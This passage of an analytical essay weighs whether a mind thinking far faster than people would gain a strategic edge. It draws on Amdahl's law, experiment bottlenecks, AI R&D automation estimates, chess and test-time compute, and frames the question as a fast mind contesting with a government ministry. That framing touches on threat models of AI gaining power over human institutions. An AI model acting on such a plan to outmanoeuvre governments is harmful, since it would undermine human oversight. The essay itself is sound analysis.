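If a fifth of the project is waiting, a mind a million times faster than people would finish it barely sooner than one a hundred times faster. Beyond that point, shortening the wait helps much more than thinking faster. Halving the wait would double the project's speed, while thinking another thousand times faster would hardly change it. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Duraisamy (2025) expects a similar pattern without using the formula, with dramatic gains where intelligence is the limit, modest ones in mixed work and hardly any at truly physical bottlenecks.

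Amodei forecasts a century of progress in biology in five to ten years. If AI did nothing to reduce the waiting, this would be possible only if waiting made up at most 5 to 10 per cent of biologists' time now. That seems low for a field in which, by his own account, animal experiments take months and human ones often take years. The forecast therefore depends on AI making experiments quicker or fewer, or running more of them at once, as he expects it to.

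A speedup can matter in a contest even if the outside world keeps it small. A side that works five times faster than its rival does in two years what takes the rival ten. That eight-year lead could be enough to win an arms race, provided the rival fails to catch up or interfere in the meantime, even if nothing much happens overnight, which is Kelly's reason for telling his readers they can relax.

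Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can substitute for the slow part of the work. The economist Benjamin Jones relaxes this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), which models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between tasks that machines can do and tasks that still need people. A parameter θ, always below zero, measures how badly a weak task holds back the rest. As θ falls towards minus infinity, no task can make up for another and the model reduces to Amdahl's law, with *f* as the share of tasks that machines can do. At θ = −1 the bottleneck is milder, and the maximum speedup rises from 1/(1 − *f*) to 1/(1 − *f*)². If machines start out only matching people on cost, unlimited improvement at half the tasks would then make progress four times as fast instead of twice as fast. Unlimited improvement at four-fifths of the tasks would make it 25 times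 as fast instead of five.

How much this helps a fast mind depends on whether extra thought can replace waiting. Sometimes it can, as when a careful calculation makes a prototype unnecessary. But a richer laboratory can only buy more test rigs, and testing the battery on each rig still takes 83 days.

### More thought, fewer experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, argues that an AI could choose its experiments better, make them smaller and faster, and run many at once. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. A mind running 10,000 times faster could finish a project that was half waiting only about twice as fast, but if the extra thought also cut the waiting a hundredfold, it could finish almost 200 times as fast.

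A mind that is only faster would have to reduce the number of experiments by spending longer on their design, and this sometimes works. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one by one could take 999 tests. A more careful researcher could instead number the compounds in binary and make ten mixtures, one for each binary digit, with each mixture containing the compounds that have a 1 in that position. If the compounds don't interfere with one another, each test gives one digit of the active compound's number, and all ten tests can run at the same time. Further thought couldn't reduce the number of tests to nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

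People already know this trick, however, so a fast mind gains an advantage only from better designs that they have not had time to find. *Think Twice* offers some historical evidence that people take a long time to find such designs. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first well-documented flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to show cells arrived only in the seventeenth century.

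It is hard to tell whether more hours of thought would have brought these inventions forward. Millions of people in the ancient world had some time to think, but they may have lacked the idea or a reason to look for it. Amodei's example of CRISPR, a method for editing genes, is better because professionals were working in the field. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system it comes from since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool. He adds that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries. This suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments, which supports the case for better minds at least as much as the case for faster ones.

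Running experiments in parallel is more plausible, since people already do it. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also proposes shrinking experiments, for example by dropping a grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of a hundredth of a millimetre takes about 1.4 milliseconds, so thousands of trials would fit into the roughly three seconds a weight takes to fall from the tower. Shrinking does not speed up a biology experiment on what a cell does over a month, because cells in a smaller dish do not age any faster.

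Some delays come from how laboratories are organized, though, rather than from nature. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a San Francisco company called Capable that announced a laboratory able to go from drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six components was AI for drug design. The company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. A fast mind could plan such a laboratory, but ordinary people planned this one, and it saved time by having staff and equipment ready when the design arrived.

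*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers were all produced within six years. It makes a rough guess that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. Work on several of those technologies had begun earlier, but the example suggests that people can remove much of the waiting found in peacetime if they spend enough money. This counts against Kelly's picture of a fixed calendar, but it is little evidence for the effect of faster thinking, since nobody was thinking any faster during the war.

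### Experiments inside a computer

Simulation could replace slow experiments with computation. Kelly expects people to simulate atoms and cells eventually, but he says they will still have to check each simulation against the real process, which runs at its own pace. *Think Twice* replies that a model needs checking only once. After researchers have verified part of it, they can run that part millions of times faster than the real process and reuse it in every later project. Engineers already design large bridges this way, by calculating from known laws instead of building trial bridges.

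The reply is right about bridges because the relevant physics is well known and the calculations take little computing power. Molecules are harder to simulate. *Think Twice* noted in 2013 that huge computers could follow a few hundred atoms for a few microseconds, and it relied on future "nanocomputers" to do better. Progress since then has come partly from DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating every movement of their atoms. AlphaFold took over much of the work in one step of the scenario Kelly mocked. But it can make these predictions quickly only because it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

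Simulations also take time to run. If a mind runs 10,000 times faster than a person but its simulator runs on ordinary hardware, an hour-long simulation takes about 14 months of the mind's subjective time. Simulation helps only to the extent that the simulator runs faster than the events it simulates, and the mind's own speed doesn't make the simulator faster.

### Choosing another route

A strategist, unlike a cancer researcher, can choose what to work on. Someone who wants power over a ministry may not need a new drug or battery if software, money or persuasion would do. The strategist can therefore partly choose how much of the work is thinking, so an average over ordinary human projects could be badly misleading.

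Suppose there are two ways to reach a goal. One takes people two years, half of it spent thinking, and the other takes them 20 years, 99 per cent of it spent thinking. People choose the two-year route. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster would still need about a year for that route, because the waiting alone takes a year, but it could complete the other in about 74 days. It would then finish in about a tenth of the time people take, rather than half, using a method its rivals had dismissed as too slow. I think this is the best reply to Kelly, because the mind would need neither a new laboratory nor better judgement.

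Thinking faster gives a strategic advantage only if some route to that advantage consists mostly of thinking. Software comes closest, because a finished program can run at once, though the people it targets may restore a backup the next day. Markets carry out orders in a fraction of a second, but a trader who correctly forecasts an election gets paid only after the vote. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at such forecasts, because they think forecasting, unlike chess, does not reward huge amounts of calculation. Thinking takes up little of the time persuasion needs. A fast mind can approach many people at once, but each of them still takes as long as ever to read a message, have doubts and ask a friend.

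### Slow corporations

Research on AI itself looks like a promising route because its experiments run on computers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the gain by imagining three companies with the same total computing power but different workforces.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
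| Working time for each | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality of researchers | none above the median | the usual mix | all world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that it would need at most a tenth of its time to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would do only slightly better, has to explain why the two steps have such different effects.

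Here too, the speed, number and quality of researchers change together. AutomatedCorp has 50 times the staff and 50 times the working time, or 2,500 times as many hours of research, and all its researchers are excellent. A guess that this would produce a 20-fold gain already assumes severe bottlenecks. Under Amdahl's law, a 50-fold increase in thinking speed alone would produce a 20-fold gain only if AI research were about 97 per cent thinking. The factor of 50 in working time also includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination, so faster thinking accounts for only part of it.

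Amdahl's law also gives a reason for the two steps to differ. Suppose thinking takes 18 per cent of NormalCorp's time. If everyone there thought 50 times more slowly, the work would take almost ten times as long, but if they thought 50 times faster, it would go only about 1.2 times as fast. Speeding up a small part of a job saves at most the time that part used to take, while slowing it down can add any amount of delay.

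Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate objections of this type with a story about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could run the same thought experiment with themselves as NormalCorp, and would be wrong to conclude that faster thinking was of little use. People who do not know whether they are in the aliens' position should therefore expect similar gains. But the aliens could find out which position they are in by timing their own work. With the figures above, thinking would take up about 92 per cent of their working time, compared with 18 per cent for people. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments could settle the question, but doubt that analysing how AI research works could.

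They also consider an analogy with farming. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. They answer that AI research has already coped with a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power in about 12 years, so it doesn't depend on a narrow balance between researchers and computers. This is decent evidence that the field can use very different mixtures of the two, but weaker evidence about thinking speed, which nobody has varied by nearly as much.

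Experiments are the larger difficulty. Taken literally, the analogy would let AutomatedCorp spend five of its 50 years on a single training run. But it actually has one calendar year, so it would have to fit the same computation into about five weeks by using 50 times as many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difference. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the difference matters, because training runs contain computations that must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run takes faster chips or some other technical advance. To a researcher who thinks 50 times faster than a person, a month-long run would seem to last more than four years.

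That researcher could spend the four years planning what to do with every possible result. The planning would help, as it does between moves in a turn-based game, but the researcher would still have to wait for the result before starting the next experiment.

### Where AI-assisted research waits in 2026

Data from Anthropic give some idea of what slows research down once machines do much of the work. The company's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of it. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code are a poor measure of progress. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure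 was somewhat lower.

People became the bottleneck. Claude produced code faster than engineers could review it, and employees had far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law. If the fourfold estimate were right, the work that AI had not sped up could have been at most a quarter of the original job, but that quarter would now take up most of the day.

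Experiments moved quickly where people were less involved. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also worked in parallel and put in perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers, so the number of agents may explain as much of their success as their speed.

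None of these figures measures the thinking share directly. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how well AI research divides among many workers, and proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period. A test of speed would instead keep the group size fixed and vary the agents' speed, much as the StarCraft experiment did with a single player.

Anthropic expects that if AI also took over review, computing power would set the pace of AI research. It expects older limits to remain outside the laboratory, since no amount of intelligence can reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed, or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution. Human review differs from these limits because a company can drop it at any time. When Anthropic tested automated review on the bugs behind its own past failures, it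 found that the tool would have caught about a third of them. A competitor that relied on automated review alone would move faster than one that waited for its engineers, but it would also release more mistakes.

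## The case that judgement matters more than speed

The outside world doesn't slow a fast mind down on problems that need only thought, but the mind could still fail at them if its extra hours stopped producing new ideas. Those who think judgement matters more than speed expect this to happen early. In their view, a slower opponent with better judgement would beat a fast mind that spent a subjective century going over the ideas it had in its first week.

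### Fast dogs and average physicists

Vinge asked whether a thousand years of doggy living, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight, and he evidently expected the answer to be no. He didn't think speed was useless, since the question comes just after his example of a fast-thinking prisoner who does escape. But he doubted that a mind of fixed ability could make good use of unlimited time. He expected such a mind to end up going round in circles, like a loop of tape, within a few thousand years. A mind running at a million times human speed would live through 3,000 years in about 26 hours.

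AISafety.info makes a similar point about people, claiming that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. If that is right, a lot of competent thinking cannot replace a small amount of exceptional thinking.

The obvious reply to Vinge is that the mind in question is a fast human, not a fast dog. A dog, unlike a person, cannot write down what it worked out last year, follow a proof or learn a subject from a book, so its thousandth year starts more or less where its first did. The example therefore shows that some minds have a limit that more time doesn't raise, but it gives little evidence about where the human limit is.

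The physicists are closer to the case at hand, but the claim is about many minds rather than one mind with more time. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907 to the finished equations in 1915, and he had to learn a new branch of geometry on the way. A crowd cannot take the later steps before somebody has taken the earlier ones. One average physicist running 10,000 times faster would have 80,000 subjective years in the same period, ample time to learn the geometry and try thousands of wrong theories, and so might succeed where the crowd failed.

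It is harder to say whether the physicist would ever start down the right path. David Deutsch points out that our ancestors could already think creatively hundreds of thousands of years ago, yet invented almost nothing for most of that time. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he blames cultures that trained children out of having new ideas. If he is right, minds of human quality can go through an enormous amount of subjective time without making progress. A fast mind thinking alone has no parents to suppress its ideas, but it also has nobody to tell it when it is stuck.

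### Deutsch's universality argument

Deutsch himself rejects the conclusion that better minds would have thoughts closed to ordinary ones. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. Human brains are universal in this sense, so they can think anything a machine can, limited only by speed and memory, and technology can supply more of both. On this view, Vinge's strong superhumanity doesn't exist, and any mind's hardware could be better than a human's only in speed and memory.

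The second part of the argument is about understanding. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online forum discussion, opens with passages from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In them he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack speed or memory, they can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If they lack something that no machine could supply, then people could never explain part of the world, and he regards that claim as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

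Deutsch would agree with Vinge about the dog, but for a reason that does not apply to people. He holds that a mind either can create explanations or cannot. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tested this view with the example of a cat that climbs on to a counter and jumps at a door handle, having never seen another cat do so. The cat seems to have formed a theory and tried it out. Deutsch answered that a sophisticated inherited program can cope with new surroundings without any creativity, just as a wolf can chase a rabbit through trees it has never seen.

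Earlier in the interview, Patel had asked whether American adults who score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey could have invented quantum computing. More than a fifth score at that level, where they cannot reliably total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that, except in people with brain defects, the obstacle is software, meaning what they have learned, what they care about and what their culture has taught them. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which is hard to explain if upbringing is what matters. Deutsch replied that parents might unknowingly treat children differently because of some trait that twins share. That is possible, but he could not name the trait, and Patel's explanation is simpler.

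Their disagreement matters less here than it may seem. A sped-up copy of an average physicist would have both the physicist's hardware and software, so if the software is what makes the physicist average, the copy would be just as average, at least until it learned to think differently.

Universality also does not account for how long a computation takes. Deutsch told Patel that many travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer to solve than the universe will last. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that efficiency is more than a practical matter, even once we know that something can be computed.

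Anyone with the complete program of Einstein's brain could, in principle, work through it with a pencil and arrive at general relativity, and a fast enough clerk could do it in a day. But the clerk would need the program, and we can't infer from universality how to find it or how long the search would take. A commenter in the forum discussion similarly argued that as a small child he could have learned every symbol manipulation used in semiconductor physics, but he would have had no idea why he was doing any of it and could not have recovered a step he forgot.

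Minds that can in principle think the same thoughts may still differ enormously in which thoughts they reach by a given deadline. The contest with the ministry depends on how much a decision improves when the same mind thinks about it for longer.

### What a million-fold speed-up can solve

For problems with a precise form, the benefit of extra speed depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Let *W*(*n*) be the number of steps that a problem of size *n* requires. A mind that becomes *s* times faster can handle a problem of size *m* in the time it used to need for size *n*, where *W*(*m*) = *s* × *W*(*n*). The table shows the solutions for a speed-up of one million.

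| How the work grows | New feasible size | If the old limit was 40 |
|---|---|---|
| as 2ⁿ | *n* + 20 | 60 |
| as *n*³ | 100 × *n* | 4,000 |
| as *n*² | 1,000 × *n* | 40,000 |
| as *n* | 1,000,000 × *n* | 40,000,000 |

The first row is so small because each increase of one in *n* doubles the work, and a million is only about 20 doublings.

Both kinds of growth could occur in the treaty. Suppose there are *n* optional clauses, and the value of a package depends on the whole combination so irregularly that finding the best one requires comparing them all. If the officials can compare every package of 10 clauses in a day, a mind running 365 times faster can manage 18 clauses, and a mind running a million times faster about 30. But if the task is to check every pair of clauses for a contradiction, the work grows roughly as *n*². In the time the officials take to check 10 clauses, the mind running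 365 times faster can check about 190.

A better method can change how quickly the work grows with the size of a problem. Suppose 100 switches are each on or off, and 100 rules each state whether an odd or even number of certain switches must be on. Trying every setting takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. At a billion attempts per second, that is about 40 trillion years, and a machine a million times faster would still need 40 million years. But a student who knows how to eliminate unknowns one at a time, as in school algebra, can solve the problem in about a million simple steps. No realistic advantage in speed would let someone who doesn't know the method beat someone who does.

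A small change to the rules makes the problem much harder. In 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, each rule is met when at least one of up to three switches is in the position specified for it. No fast method like the student's is known. The best earlier algorithms took about 1.31ⁿ steps for *n* switches, so a million-fold speed-up would let them handle only about 50 more switches in the same time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least *c*ⁿ steps for some fixed *c* greater than 1. A faster computer cannot get around such a limit, because *c*ⁿ divided by a million still grows as *c*ⁿ.

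In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time eventually falls below *c*ⁿ for every *c* greater than 1. This improvement required better ideas, because a faster clock only reduces running time by a constant factor.

But nobody will use the algorithm to solve a real problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, worked out how large a problem must be before the new method beats the best old ones. In the easiest case, with as many rules as switches, the original version needed about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules. Majdoddin's improvements cut this to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the improved estimate is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion.

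The method turns the problem into a sum over a network of connected tables, splits the sum into pieces that are easier to compute, merges groups of tables and repeats. Every round squares the number of tables but cuts the exponent by only a constant factor, so a large saving requires an enormous network, which is why these sizes are so large. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad family that includes this one can help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. OpenAI's algorithm has the same weakness. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

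Even in theory, the improvement is slight. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) calls the new algorithms "slightly subexponential" and argues that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible. That hypothesis rules out running times of about 2 to the power *n*^*c* for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. If the hypothesis is correct, 3-SAT remains very hard for both fast minds and clever ones.

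The 3SUM problem is an opposite case, in which extra speed would help more than a better algorithm on lists of practical size. The problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and decades of work had produced only small improvements. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the work, ignoring constant factors, which may well cancel out the saving. It would not halve the work until the list had about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers. By comparison, running the textbook method a million times faster would let it handle a list a thousand times longer in the same time.

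A new idea can therefore help more than any increase in speed, or less than a year's improvement in hardware. The 3SUM result is valuable for more than its exponent, because known links between problems mean the improvement also applies to shortest paths, the comparison of tree-shaped data and many other tasks. Greater speed, however, helps with every task from the start.

The origin of the 3SUM algorithm also gives some support to the case for speed. The algorithm modifies a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, skipping the operations that only produce unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried this approach with a later and better-known set of identities, without success. Claude's version works because it uses an older identity, discovered by Arnold Schönhage, which has the right pattern of zeros. The experts had the general idea but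 were missing one identity from a published list. An equally able mind with a subjective century to work on the problem might well have tried every identity on that list.

### Chess programs

Chess provides the longest record of trade-offs between speed and judgement. Deutsch claims that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from narrowing the program's search to promising moves. He leaves out the effect of hardware, which became enormously faster over the same period.

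IBM's Deep Blue is the best-known example of what speed can do. It lost a match to Garry Kasparov by 4 points to 2 in 1996 and beat him by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, later reported that it examined an average of 126 million positions per second in the 1997 match. A grandmaster considers a few positions per second at most, so Deep Blue examined tens of millions of times as many positions as Kasparov, who understood each one far better.

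IBM had improved more than the machine's speed between the matches. The 1996 machine had examined 50 to 100 million positions per second, so the new one was at most about two and a half times as fast. IBM had also built new chips that recognised more features of a position, and grandmasters had helped to tune the new machine's play. Two matches of six games are too few to separate these effects.

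Later chess programs played well at much lower search speeds. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires. It played at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second, less than a six-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Twelve years of better programming had made up for most of the difference in hardware, although the phone's opponents were much weaker than Kasparov.

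Playing a chess program against a copy that thinks for longer shows how much extra time helps. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, did something similar around 1980 with versions that looked different numbers of moves ahead. Each extra half-move added roughly 200 rating points but took about five or six times as much computation, so doubling the speed added about 80 points. A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is 50 to 70 points per doubling, with smaller gains in longer games. A player with a 70-point advantage scores about 60 per cent.

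If every doubling added 50 rating points, the 20 doublings in a million-fold speed-up would add 1,000, roughly the gap between a good club player and the world champion. The true gain would probably be smaller, because each doubling adds less than the last and good players draw more often. But even 500 points would be a huge advantage from time alone.

Better judgement can be worth as much as speed. In a 2018 paper in *Science*, DeepMind reported a 1,000-game chess match between AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, and Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, yet it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still beat Stockfish when DeepMind gave it a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did.

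This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of judgement. AlphaZero examined fewer positions per second than Stockfish, but it was not slower in calculations per second, because it ran on specialised chips and its neural network did far more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish's evaluation did. Part of what looks like judgement was therefore computation on each position, in addition to the much larger amount used in training.

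In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how computation used in training trades off against computation used during play. He trained many AlphaZero-style players at Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect opposite edges of a board, and varied both amounts. With ten times as much training, a player could reach the same strength using about a fifteenth as much computation during a game, until it was barely searching at all. Players could also make up for less training by thinking more, at the same rate.

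Thinking fast is unusually useful in board games. The rules are fully known, so a player can work out exactly which position any line of play leads to, and the end of the game shows unambiguously who has won. A diplomat imagining how a ministry will reply to a draft has neither advantage, and if the diplomat misunderstands the ministry, imagining more replies will not correct the mistake.

### People with more time

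Evidence about human thinkers is more relevant, because the fast mind has human judgement. Psychologists have used chess too, since the same people play it at very different speeds. In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to look for serious mistakes in leading grandmasters' games. The players made about a third more serious mistakes per move in rapid games than in slow ones. Extra time helps even experts, who might be expected to recognise the right move at a glance.

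But thinking time changes the ranking of chess players surprisingly little. In 2004 the psychologist Bruce Burns examined blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 per cent of the usual time. Players' blitz results still accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in their normal ratings, so most of the difference between strong and weak players is already present in the first few seconds of thought.

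In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon examined the records of Kasparov's simultaneous exhibitions, where he played four to eight strong opponents at once. He had only a fraction of the usual time for each game but performed only about 100 rating points below his tournament level. These exhibitions were very close to a contest between speed and judgement. His opponents had several times as long to think as he did, and he usually beat them.

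But the difference in time was small by the standards of the speed-up debate: a factor of six is less than three doublings. If a doubling were worth as much to a person as to a chess program, six times as much thinking would add 130 to 180 points, which is not far from what Kasparov lost. Nobody has tested a grandmaster with 365 times as long as Kasparov, who might be a much stronger opponent.

A 2004 study of the SAT, an American university entrance test, provides evidence from people who are not experts. Brent Bridgeman and colleagues removed questions from some sections but left the time limit unchanged, which gave students up to about 50 per cent more time per question. They then compared results on the questions that all versions shared. On a scale from 200 to 800, the extra time raised verbal scores by less than 10 points and mathematics scores by less than 30. High scorers gained most,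 and students who scored 400 or lower did not gain at all.

The last result suggests that extra time does not make up for poor judgement, because the students who most needed help gained nothing from the extra minutes. However, most students can already finish most of the test, and another half-minute on a question is not enough to learn the mathematics behind it. A fast mind could take a course in the middle of the test. The SAT results are therefore better evidence about the effect of rereading a question than about the effect of years of study.

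### Language models that think for longer

Researchers can give a language model more time without changing it by increasing its test-time compute, the computation it uses to answer a question. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, a 2024 paper by Charlie Snell and colleagues, compared this with better judgement by giving a small model extra computation on mathematics problems and testing it against a model about 14 times larger that answered straight away. On easy and intermediate problems, which the small model sometimes solved unaided, the extra computation could make it the better of the two. On the hardest problems, extra computation did little and the larger model did better.

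The treaty's loophole was similar, since extra hours helped only a reader with some chance of noticing it. Suppose a reader has a 1 per cent chance per hour of solving each problem in half of a ministry's workload, and no chance of solving any in the other half. The reader would solve about 32 per cent of all the problems after 100 hours and almost exactly 50 per cent after a year of continuous work, and a thousand more years would add nothing. A reader with better judgement would have a chance of solving some of the problems in the other half.

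Other studies have found curves that flatten like this. In *s1*, a paper from early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model think for longer by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Its score on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of two problems out of 30. Results levelled off after about six additions, and pushing the model further tended to send it into repetitive loops.

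Large increases in computation can still improve results. OpenAI's o3 model, presented in December 2024, scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation, which removed about half of its remaining errors. The extra computation went to more attempts at each puzzle rather than one longer line of thought, but a fast mind could make those attempts one after another.

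Making many attempts is useful only if the mind can tell which one is right. Bradley Brown and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper. They had a model try up to 250 times to fix each of a set of real software faults, and ran automatic tests on every attempt. A single attempt fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults, while at least one of 250 attempts fixed 56 per cent. On mathematics problems with no automatic check, more attempts also made the models more likely to produce at least one correct answer. But the usual ways of choosing among the answers, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, and often missed a correct answer that the models had produced.

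More thinking can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a 2025 paper, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave models a question about how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange had, and added an irrelevant remark about a 61 per cent probability. Some Claude models got this wrong more often when they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant number. Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models gave less weight to hours of study, a relevant factor, and more to plausible but irrelevant details.

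An official trying to guess another country's intentions faces a similar risk. After a year studying one ambiguous telegram, the official may have built an elaborate theory to explain what was only a typing error. A fast mind can guard against this by stopping early or by setting aside its later theories, but it needs judgement to know when to stop.

These models are old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones can make use of far more thinking. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (word fragments). That is roughly ten million words, which would take a person about seven weeks to say without a break. The model evidently did not start repeating itself after a few thousand words, as the one in *s1* did.

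Seven weeks is a short time for a result that is sometimes credited to sheer computation. Complexity theorists had 27 years to refute the hypothesis and must together have spent far more than seven weeks thinking about it. If they had lacked only hours of thought, somebody should have found the algorithm sooner. However, many of them believed the hypothesis, so few may have spent those hours trying to refute it. Anthropic also gives only a total for the successful run, which leaves out any failures and could include several lines of work in parallel.

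The experiments suggest that better judgement extends how long further thinking remains useful. A dog gains nothing from a second year of thinking, a small model gains from a few thousand words, and a strong model gains from millions. A mind with human judgement lies somewhere along this range, but nobody knows how many years a capable person could spend on one problem before more years became worthless. Genewein and colleagues expect faster processing to give AI a major advantage over biological minds even under diminishing returns, which is reasonable so long as the returns do not fall to zero. They add that a superintelligence would still be subject to the limits of computational complexity.

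### Where time can replace judgement

Time is a good substitute for judgement when a mind can occasionally come up with the right answer, recognise it, and search the possibilities before they become too numerous. This is true of repairing software with automatic tests and of many mathematical proofs, since checking each step of a proof is much easier than finding it. Training matters less in such work because a mind can replace a good first guess with a thousand poor ones and a reliable check. Much of the treaty work is similar. A fast mind could find contradictory clauses, compare every precedent and correct its arithmetic as well as a much better lawyer could in the time available.

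Speed cannot substitute for judgement in three cases. If a mind has no chance of having an idea, more hours of thought will not supply it, although they may let the mind learn the subject from which the idea comes. If the number of possibilities to search doubles with each item added to a problem, more hours let the mind handle only a few more items. And if the mind cannot tell good answers from bad, more hours give it a longer list from which it will still choose badly. Predicting whether a foreign minister is bluffing has this last problem. There may be only two possible answers, both of which occur to the officials in the first minute, and the officials cannot confirm either until the minister acts.

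A slow opponent with better judgement would therefore do best to compete over questions whose answers are hard to check. For example, a ministry that reads people well could keep its real aims out of its drafts, so that the fast mind could not easily find them by analysing the wording. The fast mind would do better in a contest over detailed texts, software or anything else that it can test privately. Even if wiser officials made better choices about what to ask for, it could still out-negotiate them on every clause.

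A sped-up dog is a poor guide to how a fast mind would fare against a government ministry, because the dog would fail both at tasks that mainly take time and at tasks that take judgement. A person who had a year to think for each of the ministry's days would be formidable at the first kind of task and perhaps no better than the officials at the second. How much the extra time helps depends partly on who the officials are, since an average person with a year to think may still misread a minister whom an experienced diplomat would read correctly over lunch.

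## The case that slower rivals can match a faster one

A ministry with slower officials and no better judgement could still match a faster rival by preventing the extra speed from giving that rival an advantage. It could buy fast machines of its own, divide the work among more people, decide its responses in advance, or slow the whole contest down. Organisations already use all of these methods against faster rivals, so the evidence comes from real contests in finance and computer security.

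### Four ways to match speed

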